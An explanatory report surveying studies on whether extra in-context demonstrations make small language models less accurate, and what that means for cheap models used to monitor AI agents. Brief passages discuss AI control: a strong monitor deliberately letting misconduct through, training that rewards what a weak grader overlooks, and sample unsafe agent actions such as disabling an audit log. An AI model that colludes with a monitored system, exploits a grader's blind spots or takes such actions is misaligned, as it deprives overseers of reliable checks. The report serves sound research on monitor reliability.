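# When extra demonstrations make small models worse, and what that means for cheap monitors

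## What are demonstrations, and why might a cheap monitor need a longer prompt?

In-context learning is when a language model uses worked examples, or demonstrations, in its prompt to do a task. For example, to sort customer emails into complaints and enquiries, someone can paste in a few labelled emails followed by a new one, and the model will usually label the new one in the same way. Researchers have known since 2020 that this works and that more examples tend to help. But they have since found cases where more examples hurt, and some small models lose most of their accuracy. AI companies use cheap models to check what larger ones do, which requires the cheap models to read a lot of text. Do these small models become unreliable as operators give them more to read?

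In this report, a "small" model is an open model (one whose weights anyone can download) with up to about 14 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If a laboratory doesn't publish its models' sizes, "small" means its cheapest tier.

### Tokens, context and demonstrations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives an average of about 0.7 words per token for GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year. The context is everything the model reads before it answers, and the context window is the most text it can take in at once.

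A demonstration, or shot, is an input together with its answer. A k-shot prompt holds k of them. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models*, write the layout as q₁ a₁ … qₖ aₖ q\*, that is, k questions with their answers and then the question that still needs one. A prompt for checking an AI system's actions might look like this at zero shots:

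```
Label the agent's action SAFE or UNSAFE.

Action: The agent emailed the customer list to an outside address.
Label:
```

And like this at two:

```
Label the agent's action SAFE or UNSAFE.

Action: The agent renamed a file in its own working folder.
Label: SAFE

Action: The agent switched off the audit log before editing the database.
Label: UNSAFE

Action: The agent emailed the customer list to an outside address.
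Label:
```

At 0.7 words per token, the first prompt is about 27 tokens long and the second about 66. The extra 39 tokens give the model some information about how to separate safe from unsafe. They also show that the answer should be a single word in capitals. Without examples, a model might write a paragraph. The demonstrations don't change the model's weights, so they have no effect on a later prompt that omits them. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from demonstrations or recognises one from its training.

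### The early view that more examples help

The first results, from 2020, set expectations. Brown and colleagues tested eight models with between 125 million and 175 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to recover a word with a random symbol or space inserted between its letters. The largest model managed 8% with instructions alone, 45% with one example and about 67% with a hundred. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy with several examples rose faster with model size than accuracy without any. These averages support the claim that small models gained less from examples than large ones, but not that examples made small models worse.

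Even the largest model did not always improve with more examples. On the Winograd schemas, 273 puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to, it scored 88.3% with no examples, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with several, though the drop from one example to several was three puzzles.

GPT-3's context window of 2,048 tokens could fit 10 to 100 demonstrations on a typical task. Luo and colleagues summarized the work of those years as showing that models generally benefit from more demonstrations, though each one adds less than the last. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could read a million tokens, nearly 500 times as many as GPT-3, and researchers began to try hundreds of examples. With more examples, Gemini improved at translation, planning and question answering, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds of examples in prompts can significantly boost LLM performance, study finds*. Its summaries of news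 articles improved up to 50 examples and then got worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

Small models also benefited greatly from more demonstrations. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) worked mostly with models of about 7 billion parameters. When they increased the number of demonstrations from 10 to 1,000, a version of Llama 2 with an extended context window gained an average of 36.8 percentage points across five classification datasets. The largest gain for any model was 50.8 points.

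That is strong evidence against any simple claim that small models cannot use long prompts, but weaker evidence about monitors. Bertsch and colleagues forced their models to choose among the valid labels, so the models could not lose accuracy by giving malformed answers. Four of the five datasets also had between 50 and 151 labels. A thousand demonstrations can show a model most of 151 labels, far more than ten can, so a good part of the gain may come from learning the list, which a monitor choosing between safe and unsafe does not need to do. Later studies have also found cases where extra examples lower accuracy.

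### What monitors do, and why operators want small ones

A monitor is a model that reads another AI system's output, or the record of its actions, and flags problems. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) treats monitors as a second layer of defence, behind the monitored model's safety training. The monitored model is often an agent, which works through a task in many steps with tools such as email or a code interpreter. The transcript is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results.

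Developers train guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard 4, specifically to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy. A judge model grades an answer or picks the better of two. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts monitors as a kind of judge.

Judges can also supervise models during training. In reinforcement learning, developers can use a judge's grades as the training signal, so the model being trained learns to produce outputs that the judge scores highly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists better reward models, which score outputs during training, among the company's ways of discouraging unsafe behaviour, but does not give their size. If a developer uses a small model as the grader, a weakness with long inputs has lasting effects, because training will reward whatever the grader overlooks.

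Operators want small monitors because monitors read so much text. The cost is roughly the number of tokens read and written times the price of each. If a transcript has 50 messages of 400 tokens each, a monitor that reads it once at the end reads 20,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the transcript so far after every message, to stop harm before it happens, reads 400 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 510,000 tokens, unless the operator can store and reuse the earlier computation.

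In August 2026 OpenAI put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the compute used to run the models being monitored. The next month it extended monitoring to all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for outside customers, "with significant compute cost" (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). Yang and colleagues mainly tested models priced below $10 per million output tokens, reasoning that monitoring is expensive to deploy.

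Speed also matters when a monitor has to approve an action before the agent takes it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that safety classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters took 50 to 90 milliseconds per check on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card.

Companies can combine monitors of different sizes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a system for sensitive domains such as biology, in which small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content for a slower reasoning model to review. OpenAI tunes the classifiers for high recall, which is necessary because the reviewer never receives what they miss. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system whose bottom layer, by October 2026, used activation probes, which are detectors that work on a model's internal signals. A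 model-based reviewer and an investigating agent sit above them. The probes do not read text, so concerns about long prompts apply to the layers that do.

Trust is another reason to use a weaker monitor. If one strong model monitors another, it might deliberately let misconduct through. *StealthBench* (2026) credits Greenblatt and colleagues with a framework in which a weaker but trusted model screens a stronger agent's actions before they take effect. "Trusted" here means that the operators judge the model too weak to deceive them deliberately. This does not establish that the model is accurate. A model that weak may well be unable to follow 20,000 tokens of tool output, which is a reason to test it on long inputs.

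### Misses, false alarms and rare events

A monitor is a classifier, and operators can measure its errors. Call a bad case that it flags a true positive (TP) and a bad case that it passes a false negative (FN). A good case that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a good case that it passes is a true negative (TN). Yang and colleagues use the first two of these measures:

- miss rate = FN / (TP + FN)
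- false alarm rate = FP / (TN + FP)
- balanced accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2

Recall is one minus the miss rate. Balanced accuracy averages the monitor's accuracy on bad cases and on good ones, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 50%.

If a monitor with a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10% reads 1,000 transcripts, 10 of which are bad, it catches 8 of the bad ones and also flags 99 of the 990 good ones. A reviewer who checks all 107 flags will find that about one in thirteen is correct. The table compares this monitor with two slightly worse ones and with one that never flags anything.

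| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged | Share of flags that are real | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 10% | 8 | 99 | 7.5% | 85% |
| More false alarms | 20% | 20% | 8 | 198 | 3.9% | 80% |
| More misses | 30% | 10% | 7 | 99 | 6.6% | 80% |
| Never flags | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | none raised | 50% |

The last monitor classifies 990 of 1,000 transcripts correctly, so plain accuracy is useless here. The two middle monitors have the same balanced accuracy, but one adds 99 wasted reviews and the other misses one more bad transcript. Which is worse depends on how much harm a bad transcript can do and how many reviewers there are. For half of the original monitor's flags to be correct at the same recall, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8%.

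Pramod and colleagues handle the problem by capping the false alarm rate at 10% and reporting recall under that cap, because misuse is rare in the real world, though not in a benchmark built to study it. Their monitors give a suspicion score from 1 to 10, and the operator decides which score raises a flag. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. In experiments on prompt length, extra text might push all of a monitor's scores up or down without changing how well it tells misuse from legitimate use. If a study reports only the miss rate, that shift would look like a gain or loss of ability.

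### More demonstrations or a longer transcript

One reason to lengthen a cheap monitor's prompt is that the alternative, training a classifier, is slow. OpenAI explains that developers of conventional safety classifiers curate thousands of labelled examples to train on, and have to train again when the policy changes. A general-purpose model can instead read the policy in its prompt, which the operator can rewrite at any time. The operator can also add demonstrations to the prompt. For example, if the monitor keeps flagging harmless file deletions, the operator can add a few harmless deletions labelled SAFE. However, OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat its own policy-reading models.

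A monitor's prompt also grows when the agent works for longer, because the monitor has to read a longer transcript. Developers have less choice about this kind of growth.

The prompt's length is about p + k·d + t, where p is the length of the instructions, k the number of demonstrations, d their average length and t the length of the transcript. In the classification datasets used by Bertsch and colleagues, d was between about 21 and 27 tokens, so a thousand demonstrations took up at most about 27,000 tokens. Six demonstrations that are each a 5,000-token transcript take up 30,000.

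Two prompts with the same token count can set a model quite different tasks, depending on whether the length comes from demonstrations or from the transcript. Extra demonstrations add labels, which the model may copy, and more examples of the answer format. They don't change the case being judged, and the operator can remove them. A longer transcript adds unlabeled material to the case itself, most of it usually innocent, so the passage that matters becomes a smaller share of what the model reads. This is context dilution, and an operator who trims the transcript to avoid it may cut out the evidence.

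The model may also process demonstrations and a transcript differently. Bertsch and colleagues found that accuracy hardly dropped when the model encoded the demonstrations in separate blocks and drew on all of them only for the final question. They hypothesize that a model with many demonstrations mostly looks up the relevant ones rather than working out a rule from the whole set. A transcript is harder to process in separate blocks, since the fault may lie in how step 4 relates to step 40.

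A 7-billion-parameter model that improves as its prompt grows to 27,000 tokens of labelled bank queries may therefore still miss one bad command in a log of the same length. A failure on the log also doesn't show that demonstrations would have hurt. Results for added demonstrations apply to longer transcripts, and vice versa, only to the extent that length itself causes them. An experiment that adds whole transcripts as demonstrations and also lengthens the transcript under review cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

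## Do more demonstrations make small models worse?

Some small models get worse with more demonstrations, and a few end up less accurate than they were with none. But other small models keep improving up to hundreds or thousands of demonstrations, and some much larger models lose accuracy after the first. Studies also differ in their tasks, scoring rules and ways of picking examples, so when a small model gets worse, its size may not be the cause.

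### Accuracy that peaks early

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on software requirements, the sentences in a specification that describe a planned program. A functional requirement states what the program must do, such as exporting a report. A non-functional requirement states a quality it must have, such as responding within two seconds. The models had to classify requirements from two public datasets, PROMISE and PURE, as functional or non-functional, with 0 to 160 demonstrations in the prompt.

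Tang and colleagues chose the demonstrations in three ways: at random, by similarity in meaning to the requirement in question, and by TF-IDF, which compares texts by their shared words and gives rare words more weight. TF-IDF worked best for six of the seven models. The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of items given a label for which that label is correct) and is high only when both are high.

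With TF-IDF, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B all peaked at roughly 5 to 20 demonstrations and then slowly declined. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, levelled off. Mistral 7B kept improving. Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the seven, got worse from the start. So GPT-4o had the same kind of curve as a 4-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model used extra demonstrations better than either.

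The difference between large and small models was clearer on a harder version of the task, with 12 classes to choose from. Scores for Gemma and both Llama models fell steeply, while the two GPT models had no significant drop and DeepSeek-V3 improved noticeably between 120 and 160 demonstrations. Mistral 7B held steady on a score that gives common classes more weight, but rose and then fell on one that counts every class equally, so its losses were probably in the rare classes. That would be a problem for a monitor, because the cases it needs to catch are rare.

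Each of these curves comes from a single split of the data into examples and test items. The curves also can't show whether the models got worse because the prompts were longer or because the demonstrations were less relevant. TF-IDF picks the closest matches first, so the average demonstration in a prompt with 160 is less like the question than in a prompt with 10.

Code translation produces a similar peak. In *When Many-Shot Prompting Fails*, Rafiei Oskooei, Cosdan and colleagues (2025) had three of Google's Gemini models translate programs between six languages, with 0, 5, 25, 125 or 625 randomly chosen examples. Their main measure, Pass@1, is the share of translated programs that compile, though the name usually means the share that pass their tests at the first attempt. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, it rose from 57.4% with no examples to 61.8% with 25, then fell to 57.9% with 625.

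Each of those percentages is based on 6,000 translations, so the sampling error is below one percentage point and the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. Going from 25 to 625 examples wiped out the benefit of the first 25 and made each translation cost over 21 times as much, but Gemini 2.0 Flash still did about as well as it had with no examples.

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, found a much sharper fall with only eight demonstrations. They had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The table shows F1 scores averaged across the four topics. Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini are cheap models of unpublished size, and Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion of its parameters for each token.

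| Model | 0 shots | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

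Llama 3.1 8B gained 34 points from its first demonstration and lost nearly all of them between the fifth and the eighth. Its 95% confidence intervals at two demonstrations (0.819 to 0.910) and eight (0.489 to 0.616) do not overlap. Dwivedi and Soni attribute its low scores at zero and eight demonstrations mainly to malformed answers. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash Lite improved slightly, but the gains were too small to confirm with 200 articles. Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the five models with no demonstrations and the worst with two.

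The confidence intervals account only for which articles were sampled for the test. Dwivedi and Soni used one fixed set of demonstrations sorted by topic, so the number of demonstrations, the particular examples and their order all change together from one column of the table to the next. A prompt with one, two or three demonstrations cannot show all four topics. A prompt with eight can show each topic twice, but because of the sorting it ends with two examples that have the same label. Llama 3.1 8B might have scored quite differently with another eight articles, or with the same eight in a different order. The results also come from only one dataset, which is an easy one.

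### Collapse to a single answer

An average score can hide the fact that a model no longer distinguishes between cases. Tang and colleagues report that Llama 3.2 3B either labeled every requirement functional or guessed when given more than 20 demonstrations. A monitor that gave every case the same label would flag everything or nothing.

Extra demonstrations seem to have strengthened Llama 3.2 3B's bias, but they may not have created it. Tang and colleagues also compared the models using the best number of TF-IDF demonstrations for each. At its best number, Llama 3.2 3B recognised 98% of the functional requirements but only 24% of the non-functional ones, a balanced accuracy of 61%, so it was already labelling most requirements as functional.

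Some of the largest reported drops in accuracy come from computer security. *When More Examples Make Your LLM Worse*, a blog post by Okuma, reports that demonstrations cut Gemma 7B's score from 77.9% to 39.9% and LLaMA-2 70B's from 68.6% to 21.0%. The post copies these figures correctly from *From Large to Mammoth* (Lin and Mohaisen, 2025), but wrongly describes them as accuracy at identifying types of software vulnerability.

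Lin and Mohaisen gave the models 140 Java files, all of them vulnerable, and asked for the identifier and a short description of each vulnerability. They then repeated the test on 138 of the files, using the other two as demonstrations. The percentages are the share of files that a model called vulnerable at all. No model named more than one vulnerability correctly, with or without demonstrations, so demonstrations could hardly have made them worse at naming types. Since every file was vulnerable, a model that answered "yes" every time would have scored 100%.

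Another of their experiments is more useful because it mixes the vulnerable files with repaired versions of the same files. The counts in the next table follow from the precision and recall that Lin and Mohaisen report. An answer that ignored the question counts as an error on either kind of file, so a score can fall well below 50%.

| Model | Demonstrations | Vulnerable files caught | Errors on repaired files | Balanced accuracy |
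|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0 | 109 of 140 | 127 of 140 | 44% |
| Gemma 7B | 2 | 64 of 139 | 84 of 139 | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 29 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 2 | 3 of 139 | 6 of 139 | 49% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 0 | 98 of 140 | 140 of 140 | 35% |
| LLaMA-2 70B | 2 | 52 of 139 | 136 of 139 | 20% |

The two demonstrations mostly made Gemma 7B flag fewer files. Its miss rate rose from 22% to 54%, but its errors on repaired files fell almost as much, so its balanced accuracy barely changed. It couldn't tell vulnerable files from repaired ones with or without the demonstrations. Mistral 7B went from 57 flags to 9, also with no real change in how well it separated the files.

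LLaMA-2 70B did get worse by this measure, but its context window was only 4,096 tokens, and two whole source files take up much of that. Lin and Mohaisen suggest a full context window as one explanation for the losses.

They got an even stranger result on C and C++ code, where none of the four models they tried with demonstrations caught any vulnerable files. CodeLLaMA 7B was wrong on every file, vulnerable or not. A model answering yes or no at random would be right about half the time, so most of CodeLLaMA's answers were probably unusable.

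Other work on vulnerabilities found much smaller losses. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities* (2025), Code Llama 70B's accuracy at spotting vulnerable functions fell from 50.9% without demonstrations to 49.3% with them, and Llama 3 70B's fell from 49.6% to 46.6%. Both models started near 50%, so they too had little ability to lose.

The two-example results still matter for anyone running a monitor, because adding two demonstrations to a working prompt may double the miss rate even if the model separates good from bad as well as before. Moving the threshold can compensate, but only if the monitor gives scores.

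### Copying the last label

A model can also lose accuracy while its answers look normal. Rostami (2026), in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?*, tested 11 open models with 0.5 to 11 billion parameters and four proprietary ones. All of them read images as well as text. The models sorted photographs, pictures of clothing and simple drawn shapes, each into four classes. On the photographs, eight of the 11 open models lost accuracy as they were given more correctly labelled demonstrations.

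Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, sorted 94% of the photographs correctly with no demonstrations and 43% with one. Its accuracy recovered to 61% with two, then fell to 44% with 16 and 38% with 64. All its answers were valid labels, so reading the output more strictly or loosely would not have changed the score. Most of the loss came with the first demonstration, when the prompt was still short, so prompt length alone is unlikely to explain it.

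Rostami measured how often the model's answer matched the label of the most recent demonstration. With a single demonstration, Qwen2-VL-2B repeated that demonstration's label 83% of the time. With more, the rate settled at around 35 to 42%. Rostami attributes nearly all of the lost accuracy to this copying, which is convincing for the first drop but less so for the later ones. The four classes were equally common, so a perfect classifier would match the last label 25% of the time by coincidence, and a rate of 35 to 42% leaves many of the errors unexplained.

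Two of the smallest models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and SmolVLM-500M, failed differently, increasingly producing text that was not a valid label. By the time their accuracy had collapsed, at least 90% of their answers were malformed.

Rostami also separated whether a model can take in demonstrations without getting worse from whether it learns anything from them. An accuracy curve combines the two. In the remapped-label test, each class name is replaced by an arbitrary word, so every cat might be labeled "alpha". A model cannot know this mapping from its training, so with no demonstrations it can only guess, with about 25% accuracy, and any improvement has to come from the prompt.

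On the photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 32% to 80% in the remapped test after 16 demonstrations, with nearly all of the gain coming after the second demonstration. Qwen2-VL-2B rose only from 28% to 35%. SmolVLM-2B's accuracy with ordinary labels was fairly stable, at 80% with no demonstrations and 73% with several, but it stayed near chance when the labels were arbitrary. It seems to have remained stable with ordinary labels by ignoring the demonstrations.

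This matters if an operator adds demonstrations to teach a monitor a new rule, for example that a certain kind of file deletion is harmless. Stable accuracy on old cases would not show that the monitor had learned the rule, so the operator would have to test it on cases where the rule changes the right answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the proprietary models, fell from 88% to 12% on the photographs after four demonstrations and then partly recovered. It did learn the remapped labels. Rostami ran the ordinary-label test only once for each proprietary model, on at most 40 images. He needed a stricter prompt to get one-word answers in the remapped test, so Sonnet's fall could partly reflect wordy answers.

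It isn't clear how far these results carry over to text-only models. Rostami added a small set of trainable weights to different parts of Qwen2-VL-2B and trained them on the remapped shapes. The weights raised accuracy on that task from 39% to 91% when placed where image information enters the language model. A similar number of weights in the late layers lowered it to 8%. A text-only monitor has no such entry point. But adding the weights to the language model's early layers worked just as well, bringing accuracy to 96%, so the fault may not be specific to images.

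The kind of task also mattered. On VQAv2, a set of open questions about pictures, Qwen2-VL-2B dropped from 0.70 to 0.62 with 16 demonstrations. On ScienceQA, which is multiple choice, it improved from 0.18 to 0.29. Rostami's explanation is that demonstrations help when the model doesn't know what form the answer should take, and hurt when they interfere with something it already does well. This fits Llama 3.1 8B's large gain after one news article and Llama 3.3 70B's immediate decline.

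### Where hundreds of demonstrations help

However, Bertsch and colleagues measured gains of up to 50.8 points in models of about 7 billion parameters. Accuracy also leveled off and fell little as demonstrations were added. Across five models and five classification datasets, with randomly chosen demonstrations, accuracy at the largest number tested was never more than 2.3 points below the model's best.

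Bertsch and colleagues got these results partly because they left out datasets on which they knew long prompts did not reliably improve accuracy. One was TacRED, where the task is to identify how two people or organisations in a sentence are related. Accuracy on TacRED was already falling between 1 demonstration and 10, which they treated as a confounding problem. Leaving out such datasets is reasonable when studying how long prompts work, but the results then provide little evidence about how often extra demonstrations do harm, because they mostly cover tasks on which the first few demonstrations help.

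They also found that sorting 1,169 demonstrations by label lowered accuracy on a 151-label dataset by 25.7 points compared with a random order. With few examples per label, sorting made little difference. Dwivedi and Soni also sorted their demonstrations, but they had at most about two per topic, so this finding is only weak evidence that the order caused Llama 3.1 8B's fall.

Bertsch and colleagues' restriction to valid labels is a more serious worry. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) let their models write freely and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference. Classification accuracy still improved steadily with more demonstrations for ordinary models such as Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, including on SuperGLUE, which has few labels per task. So small models can benefit from many demonstrations even when their answers are unrestricted and there are few labels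 to learn.

Chung and colleagues then gave the models harder problems, in geometry, number theory and detective stories. These demonstrations included a chain of thought, the written-out steps that lead to the answer. A geometry demonstration was about 30 times as long as a labelled bank query, so they stopped at 128 demonstrations. This time, the ordinary models became unstable and often got worse as demonstrations were added. Llama 3.3 70B also lost accuracy, so having more parameters did not prevent the decline.

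By contrast, Qwen3 8B and 14B, which were trained to reason before answering, improved almost steadily as demonstrations were added. On geometry, Qwen3 14B went from 66.2% with 16 demonstrations to 73.1% with 128, and wrote 24% fewer reasoning tokens. When Chung and colleagues switched off its reasoning and kept the same 128 demonstrations, it scored 65.8%. They conclude that a model needs to work through the examples to learn a method from them, and that surface resemblance is not enough.

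Their test of example selection supports this. Demonstrations that resembled the question worked better than dissimilar ones for bank queries, but worse for the reasoning problems. Two geometry problems can look alike but need different methods, so a model that imitates the most similar example can end up using the wrong method.

Chung and colleagues shuffled each set of demonstrations five times. Scores on classification tasks varied little between orders. On reasoning tasks, order mattered more as the number of demonstrations grew, for both kinds of model. An operator who tests a long prompt in only one order could easily attribute a good score to the number of demonstrations when it came from a lucky order.

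Worked solutions may also limit how long a model reasons. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a Russian base model (a model before training to follow instructions) and reports that longer solutions in the demonstrations generally raised its scores on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The developers left out demonstrations on harder problems because the examples could make the model's reasoning too short.

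Some monitoring, such as deciding whether a message breaks a simple rule, is much like sorting bank queries. Deciding whether 40 steps of an agent's work add up to sabotage is closer to the detective stories. The steady gains on classification are therefore better evidence that extra demonstrations would help with the first task than with the second.

### Does size predict the decline?

Comparing Llama 3.2 3B with DeepSeek-V3 is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the two also differ in training data, architecture and developer. Tang and colleagues suggest that 8 billion parameters may be a threshold for using demonstrations well, citing Gemma 3 4B's decline and the gap between Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. But Mistral 7B, which is below the threshold, handled extra demonstrations better than Llama 3.1 8B. With the right number of examples, Gemma 3 4B also matched GPT-4o's F1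 of 0.93 on functional and non-functional requirements. The remaining evidence is the gap between the two related Llama models, which is not enough to locate a threshold.

Comparing models from the same family is fairer. The table shows each model's score in percent with and without demonstrations. The models were given eight demonstrations for the news topics, 625 for the code, and between 4 and 16 for the photographs, depending on the model.

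| Study | Family | Task | Smaller model | Larger model | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dwivedi and Soni | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | News topics | 53 → 55 | 91 → 78 | Larger model |
| Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Flash | Code that compiles | 55 → 55 | 57 → 58 | Neither |
| Rostami | Qwen2-VL 2B, 7B | Photographs | 94 → 44 | 96 → 79 | Smaller model |
| Rostami | Qwen2.5-VL 3B, 7B | Photographs | 92 → 64 | 96 → 96 | Smaller model |
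| Rostami | LLaVA-OneVision 0.5B, 7B | Photographs | 72 → 4 | 100 → 71 | Smaller model |
| Rostami | SmolVLM 0.5B, 2B | Photographs | 60 → 40 | 80 → 73 | Smaller model |

Rostami concludes that a model's training, rather than its parameter count, determines whether it collapses. That looks right across families. Llama-3.2-11B, the largest open model in the study, fell from 84% to 24%, while SmolVLM-2B lost only 7 points. But size seems to matter within a family for these image models, since the smaller model lost more in all four families that include two sizes. The exception is among the proprietary models, where the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 held steady and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not.

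For text, the answer can depend on the baseline. With eight demonstrations, Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than with none, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 13 points lower. Compared with each model's best score, the 8B model lost 31 points and the 70B model still lost 13, so the small model looks far more fragile by this measure. The first comparison is the relevant one for an operator deciding whether to use demonstrations at all, and the second is for one who already uses two and wants to add six.

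The security results don't settle the matter either. Lin and Mohaisen tested models on vulnerable files alone. After two demonstrations, the share of files that LLaMA-2 flagged fell by 46 points at 7 billion parameters, 24 at 13 billion and 48 at 70 billion. In the LLaMA-3 family, the share fell by 35 points for the 8B model and rose by 16 for the 70B model. It fell by 66 points for Gemma 2B and 38 for Gemma 7B. Two of these three families fit the idea that demonstrations hurt smaller models more, but because every file was vulnerable, the results only show how often the models flagged files, which is poor evidence about accuracy.

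In Chung and colleagues' reasoning tests, the kind of training made a bigger difference than size. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B were both unstable, while Qwen3 8B and 14B both improved. The two pairs come from the same developer and are similar in size, but only the Qwen3 models reason before they answer. The generations differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. Still, for an operator choosing a small monitor for a prompt full of worked examples, a model's generation would have been a better guide than whether it had 8 billion or 14 billion parameters.

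## How much of the loss is a change in answer format?

A classification score can fall because the model picks the wrong label more often, or because it writes the right label in a format the scoring program can't read. Dwivedi and Soni attributed most of Llama 3.1 8B's collapse at eight demonstrations to malformed answers. If they are right, a better scoring program might recover some of the loss without changing the model.

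A language model returns text, so a program called a parser has to extract the label. Suppose a monitor must answer SAFE or UNSAFE but instead writes "Deleting the log was a serious breach." A person would take this to mean UNSAFE, but the parser finds neither word. Researchers usually count such an answer as wrong. The parse failure rate is the fraction of answers from which the parser cannot extract a label. Format drift is a change in the form of answers that raises this rate.

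A parser can also extract the wrong label. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a parser checked for the word CORRECT before INCORRECT. Because INCORRECT contains CORRECT, the parser recorded every INCORRECT verdict as CORRECT, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters appeared to get every trivia question right. A monitor's parser that checked for SAFE before UNSAFE would likewise record every UNSAFE verdict as SAFE.

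### One model, two parsers

Dwivedi and Soni scored Llama 3.3 70B's news labels with two parsers, because the first rejected so many answers.

| Demonstrations | Unreadable, first parser | F1, first parser | Unreadable, corrected parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0% | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0% | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0% | 0.715 |
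| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 2% | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 2% | 0.781 |

Between zero and five demonstrations, F1 fell by 0.540 under the first parser and by 0.122 under the corrected one. At face value, about three quarters of the apparent loss at five demonstrations came from the parser. At two demonstrations, the parser accounts for only about a third of the apparent loss, and a real loss of 0.27 in F1 remains.

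Their explanation is that longer prompts led the model to write sentences instead of bare labels. They give an example of a typical answer at five demonstrations, a sentence that describes the article and ends by classifying it as World. They say the first parser rejected this answer because of the colon and asterisks before the label. But the code they print for that parser accepts a label anywhere in the answer, regardless of case, so it would have returned World.

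As printed, the corrected parser differs from the first only in also accepting variants of one label, such as "Science & Technology". Of the 200 answers at five demonstrations, it accepted 148 that the first had rejected. If Dwivedi and Soni ran the printed code, all 148 must have been science and technology labels. Only 51 of the articles were about science and technology, so at least 97 of those answers would have been wrong, which is incompatible with an F1 of 0.785. They probably ran different code from what they published. A first parser that required an exact match would fit their description better.

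Dwivedi and Soni also capped answers at 20 tokens. In the sample answer, 19 words and several punctuation marks come before the label "World", so the cap would have cut the label off and no parser could have recovered it.

The corrected parser may also misread answers. It records the first topic name it finds, but "world" and "business" are ordinary words. If the model mentioned a business deal before choosing World, the parser would record Business. So parsing errors could explain some of the remaining loss too.

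The choice of parser changed the score greatly, but Llama 3.3 70B still scored lower with demonstrations than without them under the more lenient parser. Without the raw answers, we can't tell how much of the loss came from format and how much from judgement. Dwivedi and Soni report that Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini had no parse failures at any number of demonstrations, but they don't publish failure rates for Llama 3.1 8B, whose collapse they attribute to format. Format can't explain every collapse, since Qwen2-VL-2B lost more than half its accuracy in Rostami's photograph test while giving only valid labels.

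### Do small models keep to a format as prompts grow?

The smallest models often fail to follow the requested format even when the prompt is short. In *Large Language Models as Medical Codes Selectors* (2025), Llama 3.2 1B used the requested format in 1.5% of its answers, while every model above 4 billion parameters did so in at least 93.9%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found small models more capable. It asked judges for JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. Models with 1.5 billion parameters or more reliably included JSON in their answers, but few returned only JSON. A parser that searches for the JSON inside a longer answer would therefore accept many verdicts that a strict parser would reject.

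Larger models don't always have fewer parse failures. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the parse failure rate fell from 14.5% for Gemma 3 1B to 1.3% for Gemma 3 27B. In the Apertus family, it rose from 4.5% at 8 billion parameters to 12.3% at 70 billion.

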